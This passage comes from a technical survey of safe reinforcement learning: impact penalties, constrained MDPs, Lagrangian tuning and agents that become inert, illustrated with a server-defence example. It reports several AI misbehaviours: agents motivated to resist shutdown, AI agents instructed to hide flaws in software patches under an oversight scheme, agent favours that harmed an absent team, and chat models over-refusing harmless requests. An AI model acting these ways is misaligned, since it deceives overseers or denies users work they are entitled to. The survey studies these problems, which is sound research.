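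In gridworld tests, an exact version of this method avoided both side effects and interference. An approximate version that could handle larger boards averaged 1.04 side effects per episode on the largest board, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. When actions have predictable results, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it doesn't solve the problem of a server that restarts easily.

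Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see several problems with the proposed cure for offsetting. Many tasks, such as keeping a server available, have no moment of completion. A reward that continues after the task is complete also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may make the agent ignore other side effects. They conclude that designers still need a baseline that allows useful offsetting and prevents the harmful kind. One suggestion is to use a map of cause and effect to identify the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave in place.

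### A penalty so strong that the agent does nothing

In the *Conservative Agency* gridworlds, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal, so it could achieve nothing more on any auxiliary goal. This made the fraction in the AUP formula exactly 1 and the reward for reaching the goal 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, that reward was negative, and the agent never finished the task. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

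The harm from such paralysis depends on whether the system runs without the agent. On the three-mode server, an idle agent leaves users with full service but no protection. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that produces nothing unless the agent runs it. The agent is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't operating. If λ is high, the plant stays shut. If λ is low, the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. No value of λ fixes this, because the penalty measures the amount of waste rather than the harm it does.

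Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues object that the behaviour may jump straight from inaction to something unsafe. For example, with relative reachability and a one-hour restart, the agent leaves the three-mode server in full mode when β is above 300 and switches it off when β is below 300. A designer who lowered β in small steps would never see restricted mode.

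The choice is even harder in very sensitive environments. If every action changes the details of the future, as a person's movements slightly alter the weather, then every action looks like a large deviation. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they foresee more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, so that changes nobody could predict cancel out, but they knew of no working method that did this.

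### Later theory and the 2026 oversight method

Most work since 2020 has kept the idea of preserving options but changed what the penalty compares. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that doesn't yet know its true objective. At each step, there is a chance p that the designer reveals it. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

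(1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V(s)]

E is an average over the objectives R that the agent considers possible, and V(s) is the most it could achieve from state s under each of them. The V term represents keeping options open. It hardly changes when the three-mode server is off for an hour, but present reward can still protect the service. If the agent considers it equally likely that an hour of full service is worth 0 or 1 unit, the average is 0.5, and the agent chooses restricted mode. This again requires the designer to list the service, here as something the true objective might value.

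*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes a version of AUP among five separate objectives and ranks limiting impact above the task. If the service appears only in the task reward, low impact therefore takes priority over providing the service. This is harmless when the low-impact choice is to leave a server running, but not when the baseline is a server that is off.

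The most practical recent use of AUP is a method for supervising AI agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U(a) is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The method also sets λ automatically. After each decision, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. Harm above the target makes the agent more cautious, and harm below it makes the agent less so.

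Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software repairs, sometimes instructing the agent to hide a flaw in its most thorough patch. The cautious baseline was a patch from a brief, honest attempt.

| Setting | Share of chosen patches with a hidden flaw | Share of repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
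| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm near or below the target, which neither a fixed λ nor earlier versions of AUP could guarantee. At the 5% target, however, successful repairs fell by about half.

The guarantee depends on the baseline action never causing harm. Overman and Bayati prove that, if the overseers always score other actions at least slightly differently from the baseline, a high enough λ makes the agent choose the baseline every time. In the software test, always choosing the baseline still produced some working repairs. On the three-mode server, only off has no risk of compromise (full mode allows a compromise in one hour out of ten), so a designer who counted only compromises as harm would have to make off the baseline. A stricter target would then make the agent shut the server down more often.

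### Learning from people which changes matter

Penalties based only on the size of a change treat toxic waste and oxygen alike. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) propose that agents learn from human feedback which changes count as impact. They expect this to be easier than learning everything people value, because people who disagree about whether an act is good may still agree that it is a major one. They also consider it safer to overestimate impact than to underestimate it, because overestimating only makes the agent do less. But when people depend on the agent for a service, doing less can itself harm them.

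*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts part of this into practice. In four simulated settings, its agent efficiently learned which side effects to avoid by asking for different kinds of feedback in different situations. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high impact penalty as a signal to consult the designer before acting. This would suit a defender about to switch off a server, if someone can answer in time. Answers may come too late when many systems ask at once, as Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests showed.

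Telling an agent what its actions caused may work better than penalizing it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did favours for each other in shared software, sometimes harming a team that wasn't present. Penalizing harmful favours made the agents safer, partly because they did fewer favours. An automatic check that identified the code responsible for later errors reduced the rate of harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5% to 87%. Telling a network defender what users lost might similarly help it choose a less disruptive response, though someone would have to decide to collect that information.

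### When doing nothing is a safe reference point

Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that a baseline doesn't have to be safe, because it represents what happens by default and is meant to separate the agent's effects from everything else. On this view, an idle agent may allow a bad outcome without causing it. This is a good answer for a robot crossing a room where someone else might break a vase, but it is much less convincing for an agent whose job is to prevent the outcome, since by the same reasoning a security guard who watches a burglary has caused no harm.

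Inaction is a reasonable baseline when the system can run acceptably without the agent until a person can step in. A cleaning robot can just stop. A healthy server can usually keep serving users while its defender is idle, so an inaction baseline correctly treats a shutdown as a change. The same baseline is unsafe for a car on a motorway, where Lindner and colleagues note that doing nothing probably means a crash. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that in such cases a stepwise baseline may encourage inaction just when safety requires the agent to act. Inaction is also an unsafe baseline for a server under attack, even if it was a good one an hour earlier.

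For such systems, Lindner and colleagues suggest a baseline policy that experts know to be safe, though they acknowledge that designing one takes time and isn't always possible. A car's baseline might be to stay in the lane and slow down, and the three-mode server's could be restricted mode. With service as the auxiliary goal, the hourly deviation would then be 0.2 for full mode, 0 for restricted mode and 0.8 for off. Any λ above 0.25 would produce restricted mode, so a strong penalty would no longer leave the server exposed. But a very high λ would keep the server running even after an attacker had found a way into restricted mode, when shutting it down might be the right decision.

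## Setting limits: constrained Markov decision processes

Availability penalties and impact regularizers both need a weight, and a designer may have little idea what it should be. It is often easier to name a limit, such as at most one compromise in 20 hours or at least 90% of full service. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with limits of this kind. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

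maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, discounted in the same way, and d is the limit. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost does not exceed d. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit.

A designer can apply this to service and harm in two ways. A risk cap sets the most expected harm allowed while the agent maximizes service. A service floor sets the least service allowed while the agent minimizes harm. For the three-mode server, it is simplest to state both as hourly averages:

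| Limit | Best policy | Service | Chance of compromise per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk cap of 0.05 | Restricted 62.5% of the time, full 37.5% | 0.875 | 0.05 |
| Risk cap of 0.02 | Always restricted | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Risk cap of 0.01 | Restricted half the time, off half | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Risk cap of 0 | Always off | 0 | 0 |
| Service floor of 0.9 | Restricted half the time, full half | 0.9 | 0.06 |

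Full mode alone exceeds the cap of 0.05, while restricted mode alone leaves some of the allowed risk unused. If the agent spends a share q of its time in restricted mode and the rest in full mode, the average chance of a compromise is 0.02q + 0.10(1 − q), which equals 0.05 when q is 0.625.

The agent could toss a weighted coin every hour or follow a timetable, with five hours in restricted mode for every three in full mode. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, but a CMDP may not. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) describes how to solve a CMDP as a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of time, suitably discounted, that the agent spends on each action in each state. The server has three shares, which must add up to 1 and stay within the cap. With these two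 conditions, the linear program has an optimal solution in which at most two shares are above zero, so the agent never needs to mix more than two modes. The queue manager who admitted a fourth customer 13% of the time was also mixing actions to use up a limit.

### Why a limit of zero forces a shutdown

A cap of zero rules out every mode with any chance of a compromise. Even if restricted mode allowed only one compromise in a million hours, keeping the server off would still be the only feasible policy, because the agent can maximize service only among policies that carry no risk.

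Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue for zero limits where any violation would be a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person, because a positive limit explicitly permits some catastrophes and turns a safety requirement into a setting that engineers tune. This is a good argument when a useful policy with no violations exists, as it may for a robot that can steer around people. They prove that an idealized version of their training method eventually reaches a policy with the highest reward among those with the lowest possible cost. On the three-mode server, that policy is to keep the server off. A better learning method wouldn't change this, because shutdown is the correct solution to the problem the designer posed.

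### Turning a limit into a price

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to convert the limit into a penalty. The Lagrangian subtracts a charge for exceeding the limit from the return:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ can't be negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a "learned price of constraint violation". For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose reward is the original reward minus λ times the cost.

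A feasible policy has a cost of at most d, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its return. For any λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible return. The right λ makes this bound as low as possible. For CMDPs, under mild conditions, the lowest bound equals the best feasible return.

On the three-mode server, each compromise costs 10 units, so a cap of 0.05 allows 0.5 units of harm per hour. The Lagrangian for each mode is then

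full: 1 − 0.5λ  restricted: 0.8 + 0.3λ  off: 0.5λ

The maximum of the three lines is smallest where the lines for full and restricted mode cross, at λ = 0.25. Both equal 0.875 there, which matches the service in the table. For a cap below 0.02, the minimum is instead where the lines for restricted mode and off cross, at λ = 4.

These multipliers measure how much service each extra unit of allowed harm adds. With a service floor, the multiplier instead measures the harm added per extra unit of required service. It is 4 for floors between 0.8 and 1, and 0.25 for floors between 0 and 0.8. The best mode under the additive availability penalty changed at these same two weights. Apart from a constant, the Lagrangian for a service floor is that penalty with w equal to the multiplier.

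### Where penalties and limits differ

Any policy that is best under an additive penalty is also best under some limit. With w = 0.5, for example, the agent chooses restricted mode, and no policy with as few compromises delivers more service. However, only some limits have a best policy that the agent can be made to choose by setting w. Under a cap of 0.02, the best policy is restricted mode all the time, which any w between 0.25 and 4 also produces. Under a cap of 0.05, the best policy is a mixture of full and restricted mode, which no value of w reliably produces. If w is above 4, the agent always runs full mode and breaks the cap, and if w is a little below 4, it always runs restricted mode and gives up 0.075 of service. At exactly 4, full mode, restricted mode and every mixture of them score the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the mixture that is best under the cap.

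*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two minimum service requirements. An agent must spend at least a third of its time watching each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability meets both requirements exactly.

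No fixed combination of rewards makes the agent share its time properly. Suppose it earns 1 point per step at the base and a fixed number in each region. If both regions give less than 1, the agent does best by returning to the base after every visit, which takes up half its time and leaves too little for the regions. If a region gives more than 1, the agent stays permanently in the region with the higher reward. If both give exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

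Raising the penalty for exceeding the limit does not solve this. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that a large enough penalty always produces a feasible policy if the agent keeps track of its accumulated cost. That guarantee does not rule out shutdown, because the three-mode server's off mode is feasible under every risk cap.

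Limits also respond differently when conditions change. Suppose again that the principal values an hour of full service at 0.5 units, and that an attack raises the chance of a compromise to 0.5 in full mode and 0.1 in restricted mode. The last two columns show the value of the service minus the expected harm, per hour:

| Design | Policy before the attack | Policy during the attack | Value before | Value during |
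|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, w = 0.5 | Restricted | Off | 0.20 | 0 |
| Risk cap of 0.05 | Restricted 62.5%, full 37.5% | Restricted 50%, off 50% | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| Service floor of 0.9 | Restricted 50%, full 50% | Restricted 50%, full 50% | −0.15 | −2.55 |

Even before the attack, either limit leaves this principal worse off than shutting the server down would. Under a risk cap, the agent isn't penalized for harm below the limit, so it causes as much harm as the cap allows to gain service that is worth less than the harm. Under a service floor, the agent must deliver the required service however dangerous that becomes, so it can't shut the server down even when it should.

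A cap of 0.02 would have produced restricted mode before the attack, but to choose that cap the designer would have to know roughly what service is worth, as they would to set a penalty. Limits are better suited to requirements that really are thresholds, such as a level of uptime promised in a contract. Spoor and colleagues cite the idea that safety requirements are typically thresholds, because going further below the threshold makes a system no safer. Server compromises are different because each one does harm.

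### How agents learn the multiplier

Designers rarely know the right multiplier in advance, so most algorithms adjust it during training. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a library of such algorithms, gives the usual rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Between these updates, the agent improves its policy for the current λ. Researchers call this a primal-dual method.

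On the three-mode server with a cap of 0.05 and η = 0.1, each update in full mode raises the multiplier λ by 0.05, and each update in restricted mode lowers it by 0.03. An agent that always responds at once prefers full mode while λ is below 0.25 and restricted mode while it is above. As a result, λ hovers around 0.25, and the agent spends five updates in restricted mode for every three in full mode, which is exactly the best mixture.

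But whenever training stops, the agent is left with one mode of behavior. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train the agent to act well for every value the multipliers might take, and keep updating the multipliers after it is deployed. In the monitoring example, the multiplier for a neglected region rises until the agent goes there. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward.

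Real learners take time to respond, and the multiplier can rise much too high in the meantime. Suppose the server's agent starts in full mode and takes 100 updates to change its behaviour. By then λ has reached 5, and above 4 the best response is to switch the server off, even though meeting the cap never required that. Even if the agent responded immediately from then on, the server would stay off for 20 updates while λ fell to 4, then stay in restricted mode for another 125.

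*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traced overshooting and oscillation to the update rule, which reacts only to the accumulated excess. It added terms for the present excess and for how fast the cost is rising, as engineers do in industrial controllers. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act on images, this method consistently kept within the limits and usually did better than the other methods. The ordinary Lagrangian method stayed close to the limits but often earned the lowest reward.

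Researchers have not eliminated the problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as widely recognized even with a single multiplier, and finds that it worsens when a neural network sets a different multiplier for each state. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces oscillation with a more elaborate controller, but the evidence comes mainly from simulation.

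Another option is to do without multipliers. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, point out that a multiplier can take a long time to return to zero after the agent has met the limit, holding back the reward in the meantime. Their algorithm takes a step to reduce cost whenever the estimated cost exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise takes a step to increase reward. Wagner and colleagues object that algorithms like this spend nearly all their steps on reducing cost if violations are frequent or hard to eliminate.

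### Agents that learn to stay still

With a limit of zero, λ can rise but not fall, because no cost is below zero, as Wagner and colleagues note. If λ overshoots, it therefore stays too high. On the three-mode server with η = 0.1, the agent would leave full mode after three updates and then run in restricted mode for about 185 more while λ slowly climbed. Once λ passed 4, the agent would switch the server off permanently, but a designer who watched only the first 100 updates would see nothing wrong.

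In robot simulations, agents with very strict limits sometimes stop doing their task even though a safe way to do it may exist. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen without dropping it. Since the hand could drop the pen at most once per attempt, the cost limit was the highest acceptable chance of a drop. With lower limits, the hand dropped the pen less often but turned it less well. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing and didn't move. For their main tests with the pen and with walking robots, the researchers used a limit of 0.1 because agents learned nothing with a limit of zero.

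They attribute this to experience early in training. An agent that fails often at the start may come to expect failure everywhere and stop exploring, so it never learns otherwise. They demonstrated this on a small grid representing an island, where entering the water ended the episode with a heavy penalty. The agent had no action for standing still, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. When they gave the agent its distance from the water, it learned to reach the goal.

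Agents usually don't have this information, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to predict how many steps away danger was. In a driving simulator, this raised the success rate of one standard algorithm from 9% to 47%, while the total cost of collisions during training fell by about a quarter. The agent had been too cautious partly because it couldn't tell safe situations from dangerous ones.

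Wagner and colleagues compared their method with ten others on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with the limit set to zero. The table shows five of the methods on two tasks. In Point Goal, a robot drives to a series of targets while avoiding hazards, and in Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot hops forward without exceeding a speed limit. The reward is an average over all episodes, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

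| Method | Point Goal: safe episodes | Point Goal: reward | Hopper: safe episodes | Hopper: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 100% | 860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 1.3 | 58% | 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.09 | 60% | 72 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 100% | 880 |
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 | 100% | 4.2 |

In Point Goal, the safest methods earned negative rewards. A robot that never moved would score about zero, because the reward depends on progress towards the target, so these robots probably moved away from it, perhaps to get clear of the hazards. In Hopper Velocity, C-TRPO was always safe and earned almost nothing, while CPO and SB-TRPO were just as safe and earned about 200 times as much. A useful policy with no violations clearly existed, so here the learning method was at fault and not the limit. (The scores don't show whether the robot stood still or fell over at once.)

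Whenever the current policy exceeds the cost limit, CPO and C-TRPO try only to reduce cost. Wagner and colleagues show how this can fail when an agent must pass through a state where one action is dangerous and another is safe. Early in training, the agent sometimes picks the dangerous action. It can reduce cost by learning to pick the safe one or by avoiding the state altogether. If it avoids the state, CPO never makes the agent more likely to enter it again. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction, 75% in these tests, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward.

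Raising the limit does not reliably solve the problem. When Wagner and colleagues gave the other methods a limit of 15, the robots became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little more reward. Rewards rose modestly on the harder tasks.

How much a tighter limit hurts depends on the task. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using 25 fixed multipliers as well as automatic updates. With the standard update rule, the four navigation tasks gave these results:

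| Task | Return at a limit of 25 | Cost | Return at a limit of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 41.8 | 19.9 | 42.4 | 9.6 |
| Goal | 22.8 | 25.5 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Button | 5.6 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| Push | 4.4 | 25.4 | 0.6 | 8.9 |

The tighter limit made no real difference in Circle but cut the return by 71% in Goal and about 90% in Button. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several limits, chosen after plotting return against cost. These plots require a lot of computation, however. The whole study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time, and results varied widely between runs with the same settings.

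A service floor doesn't prevent inactivity if the agent can't learn how to meet it. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to reach a goal safely at the lowest cost. The agents barely moved when the setting that strengthens the signal from the goal was set to zero. Their costs were minimal, but they rarely reached the goal.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

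Some algorithms guarantee, with high probability, that the agent stays within its limit throughout training. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives such a guarantee, assuming the agent starts with a "strictly safe baseline policy", whose expected cost is known and below the limit. Without such a policy, an agent that knows nothing about its environment could hardly avoid violations at first.

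For a system under a risk cap, the null policy often fits this description best. The designer of the three-mode server knows, without running any tests, that its risk is zero when it is off. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, starting from off also gives a smaller bound on the reward lost during learning. The bound is proportional to 1/(C − C_b), where C is the limit and C_b is the cost of the baseline. Under a cap of 0.05, C − C_b is 0.05 for off and 0.03 for restricted mode, so the bound is two-thirds higher for an agent that starts from restricted mode.

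The guarantee requires a policy strictly within the limit, and the null policy doesn't always meet that requirement. Switching off a hospital ventilator does harm, and when the constraint is a minimum level of service, the null policy violates it as much as any policy can. When the cap is zero, no policy is strictly below it, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The choice of baseline matters most if the agent returns to it whenever it is unsure. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent tracks its costs as it acts and hands over to a conservative policy when continuing might exceed the limit. Handing over lowers its return. If the conservative policy kept the service off, every handover would cause an outage. Restricted mode also meets a cap of 0.05, and users would keep most of their service.

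Caution about unknown risks can also reduce service temporarily. Ma, Bastani and colleagues add a margin to the estimated cost of each action. In practice the margin is κ/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Suppose κ is 0.3 and the designer knows only that turning the server off is safe. After one hour in restricted mode, the estimated risk of that mode is 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.32, so under a cap of 0.05 the server can use it about 16% of the time. After 100 hours, the estimate falls to 0.05 and the server can stay in restricted mode. With a larger margin, or before there is data on any mode, there may be no feasible policy. Ma, Bastani and colleagues therefore lower κ when the measured cost is below the limit and raise it when the cost is above.

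### Averages and certainties

All the limits so far apply to averages, which can hide long losses of service. An average availability of 99% allows 87.6 hours of downtime a year. The server could be off for 14.4 minutes every day, or once for more than three and a half days, which most users would find far worse.

Averages over training can hide violations in the same way. Yu and colleagues explain that if researchers add up the differences between each episode's cost and the limit, a safe episode cancels a dangerous one. With a limit of 0.05, a server that is in full mode for one episode and off for the next goes 0.05 over the limit and then 0.05 under it. The total violation is zero, although the agent has never found an acceptable policy. A stricter measure counts only the amounts above the limit.

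*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies limits that must hold with certainty in every run. It shows that under such limits the agent needs to remember how much of its damage allowance is left. In the paper's example, going left earns a reward but causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. With an allowance of five, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. An agent without memory can't track its remaining allowance, so its only safe policy is to end the run immediately by going right, which earns the least.

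A limit that must hold every day reduces service much more than one that must hold only on average. If the three-mode server may have an average of one compromise a day, the best mixture delivers 0.85 of full service. If it may never have more than one in a day, the agent has to switch it off after the first compromise until the next day. The best policy is then to run in restricted mode and switch to full mode for the last three hours if there has been no compromise, which delivers an average of 0.65 of full service. If no compromises are allowed, the server never runs.

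The same technique can protect service. A designer could limit each outage to an hour and have the agent track how long the server has been down. The agent can guarantee this limit only if it can always restart the server, which an attacker may prevent.

In *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021) use a separate program to test each proposed action against a list of rules before the agent can take it. If the action breaks a rule, the agent receives a penalty and has to propose another. The agent can also add rules it learns, such as leaving a connection alone if cutting it always causes an intolerable loss to the business. In simulation, the trained agent defeated 99% of attacks. The rules the paper describes for that test limited the energy used for monitoring and set a minimum number of detectors per device,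 so wiping a healthy device reduced the agent's reward but didn't break either rule.

### Refusals by chat models

A chat model's service is its useful answers, and its null policy is to refuse every request. Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced a CMDP for chat models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train one scoring model on people's judgements of which answers are more helpful and another on judgements of which are more harmful. The chat model then learns to maximize average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, using a multiplier on harm that changes during training.

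Refusing everything stays within the limit but earns little for helpfulness, so it is not the best policy as long as some helpful answers are harmless. As in other CMDPs, the model has a reason to refuse too much if the multiplier overshoots, and the limit applies to an average. Because harmless answers get negative harm scores, many very safe answers can offset a dangerous one.

Tests that contain only harmful requests reward refusal, just as a count of compromises rewards a shutdown. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, therefore includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2, released that year, fully refused 38% of them when run with its original safety instructions. In 2024, Cui and colleagues tested many more models with *OR-Bench*, a much larger set of such requests, and found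 that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

A model that can only comply or refuse is like a server without a restricted mode. Someone who asks how a poison works may be a worried parent or a would-be murderer, and either a full answer or a refusal will be wrong for one of them. In 2025, OpenAI described a training method for GPT-5, called safe completion, that adds an option in between. The reward penalizes answers that break the safety rules, more heavily for serious violations, and otherwise rises with helpfulness. A refusal can earn some of this reward if the model explains why it is refusing and offers a safe alternative. The worried parent might get general information about symptoms and the number of a poison helpline, but no doses. OpenAI reported that models trained this way were safer and more helpful than models trained to choose between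 complying and refusing, and that safety improved most on requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose.

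## Does any of these designs work outside its own environment?

A penalty or limit that works on one server is more useful if it also works on the next one, and a defender trained in a simulator is useful only if it can protect a real network. Four parts of a design may or may not carry over to a new environment:

- the form of the objective, such as a charge for lost service or a cap on expected harm
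- its numbers, such as a weight of 1 or a cap of 0.05
- the trained policy, meaning the behaviour an agent learned under that objective
- the measure of service, meaning the rule that turns what users experience into a number

Part of a design can carry over to a new environment while another part fails. The Cyber Grand Challenge used product scoring in both of its events, but leaving a flaw unpatched scored zero in the qualifying event and was often the best choice in the final.

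### A second server

Suppose the principal of the three-mode server buys a second one with the same modes and the same levels of service, but with five times the risk. The chance of a compromise per hour is 0.50 in full mode, 0.10 in restricted mode and 0 when the server is off, as it was for the first server during an attack. Each compromise still costs 10 units. The principal copies three settings from the first server:

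| Setting | Policy on the first server | Policy on the second server | Service on the second | Chance of compromise per hour on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, w = 1 | Restricted | Off | 0 | 0 |
| Risk cap of 0.05 | Restricted 62.5%, full 37.5% | Restricted 50%, off 50% | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Service floor of 0.8 | Restricted | Restricted | 0.8 | 0.10 |

With w = 1, the total hourly penalty on the second server is 5 units in full mode, 1.2 in restricted mode and 1 when it is off. Restricted mode is best only when w is between 1.25 and 20, compared with 0.25 to 4 on the first server. Impact regularizers also need higher weights. With relative reachability and a 24-hour restart, β must be between about 7 and 1,200 to produce restricted mode, compared with 1.5 to 240 on the first server.

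The right policy depends on how w was chosen. Suppose first that w = 1 because users actually lose 1 unit for each hour without service. Restricted mode then delivers service worth 0.8 and allows 1 unit of expected harm, so the principal should switch the server off. In this case, the penalty leads to the right policy on both servers.

Suppose an hour of service is really worth 3 units, and the designer chose w = 1 because it produced sensible behaviour. Restricted mode on the second server is worth 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 units an hour, so switching off is a shutdown-as-solution failure. Tests on the first server would not have revealed the error, because weights of 1 and 3 both produce restricted mode there.

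| Setting | Value per hour on the second server if service is worth 1 | Value per hour if service is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, w = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk cap of 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Service floor of 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Best possible | 0 | 1.4 |

A limit can also reflect a real requirement or be tuned to one server. If a regulator allows an average of one compromise in 20 hours, the principal has to accept a server that is off half the time or pay for better protection. If a contract promises 80% of full service, restricted mode is right even though it allows five times as much harm as before. But if the designer chose the cap of 0.05 only because it left 87.5% of full service on the first server, there is no reason to keep it on the second.

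Real prices and real limits can move between servers because they are based on users' losses, a law or a contract, though a real price still needs updating if the second server has ten times as many users. A tuned setting is based on the server where the designer tuned it, so it may not work on another.

### One defender for networks of different sizes

Most neural-network defenders don't work on a computer network of a different size, because they have a fixed set of inputs and outputs for each machine. The designer has to build and train a new agent whenever the network grows.

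*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes a way around this. The agent turns its observations into a graph of machines and connections, then compresses a graph of any size into a list of 70 numbers. It uses that list to pick one of five general actions, such as restoring the most compromised machine, and a fixed rule uses the alerts to find the machine to act on.

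The researchers tested this design in CAGE Challenge 4, where defenders protect four network segments with up to 16 machines each and a fifth with up to 48. The scores are averages over 100 episodes:

| Defenders | Score per episode |
|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 |
| Standard agents, simplified reward | −6,300 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Standard agents, official reward | −2,825 |
| Five size-independent agents, simplified reward | −2,773 |
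| Copies of one size-independent agent, simplified reward | −2,048 |

Copies of a single agent did better than five agents each trained on its own segment. However, the single agent had been trained on all five segments, so the result shows that one policy can handle networks of several sizes, but not that it can handle a network it wasn't trained on.

The score also combines users' lost access with compromises and the fixed penalty for restores that Rice and colleagues found. The study doesn't report service separately, so it's unclear whether users were better off. But the size-independent agents acted in only 6–7% of steps, compared with about a third for standard agents with the official reward, and they restored fewer machines.

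The simplified reward counted the attacker's footholds and the unreliability of services, with double weight for industrial equipment. Standard agents trained on it did barely better than no defence, and they restored machines and blocked traffic more often than those trained on the official reward. The size-independent agents trained on the simplified reward did well. The researchers say the standard agents did poorly because they couldn't target their actions effectively. The same reward can therefore lead two kinds of agent to cause very different amounts of disruption in the same environment.

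### From a simulator to real machines

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The simulated network may behave differently from a real one, and the designer may present the task unrealistically. For example, some simulators give the agent "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines, which no real monitoring tool could reliably supply.

There are few figures on how much performance survives the move out of the simulator. The developers of CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, moved policies to a matching network of virtual machines, and *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites a 66% success rate for them. That figure doesn't separate attackers from defenders or show how much service users kept. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence project that had some success moving a defender from the PrimAITE simulator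 to a more realistic system, after a great deal of engineering work.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, because they separate the harm from compromises from the harm from lost availability. They trained defenders in a simulator and then ran them on a cyber range, a practice network of 37 virtual machines with simulated office workers. An automated attacker had two hours to break in. The defender could turn a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

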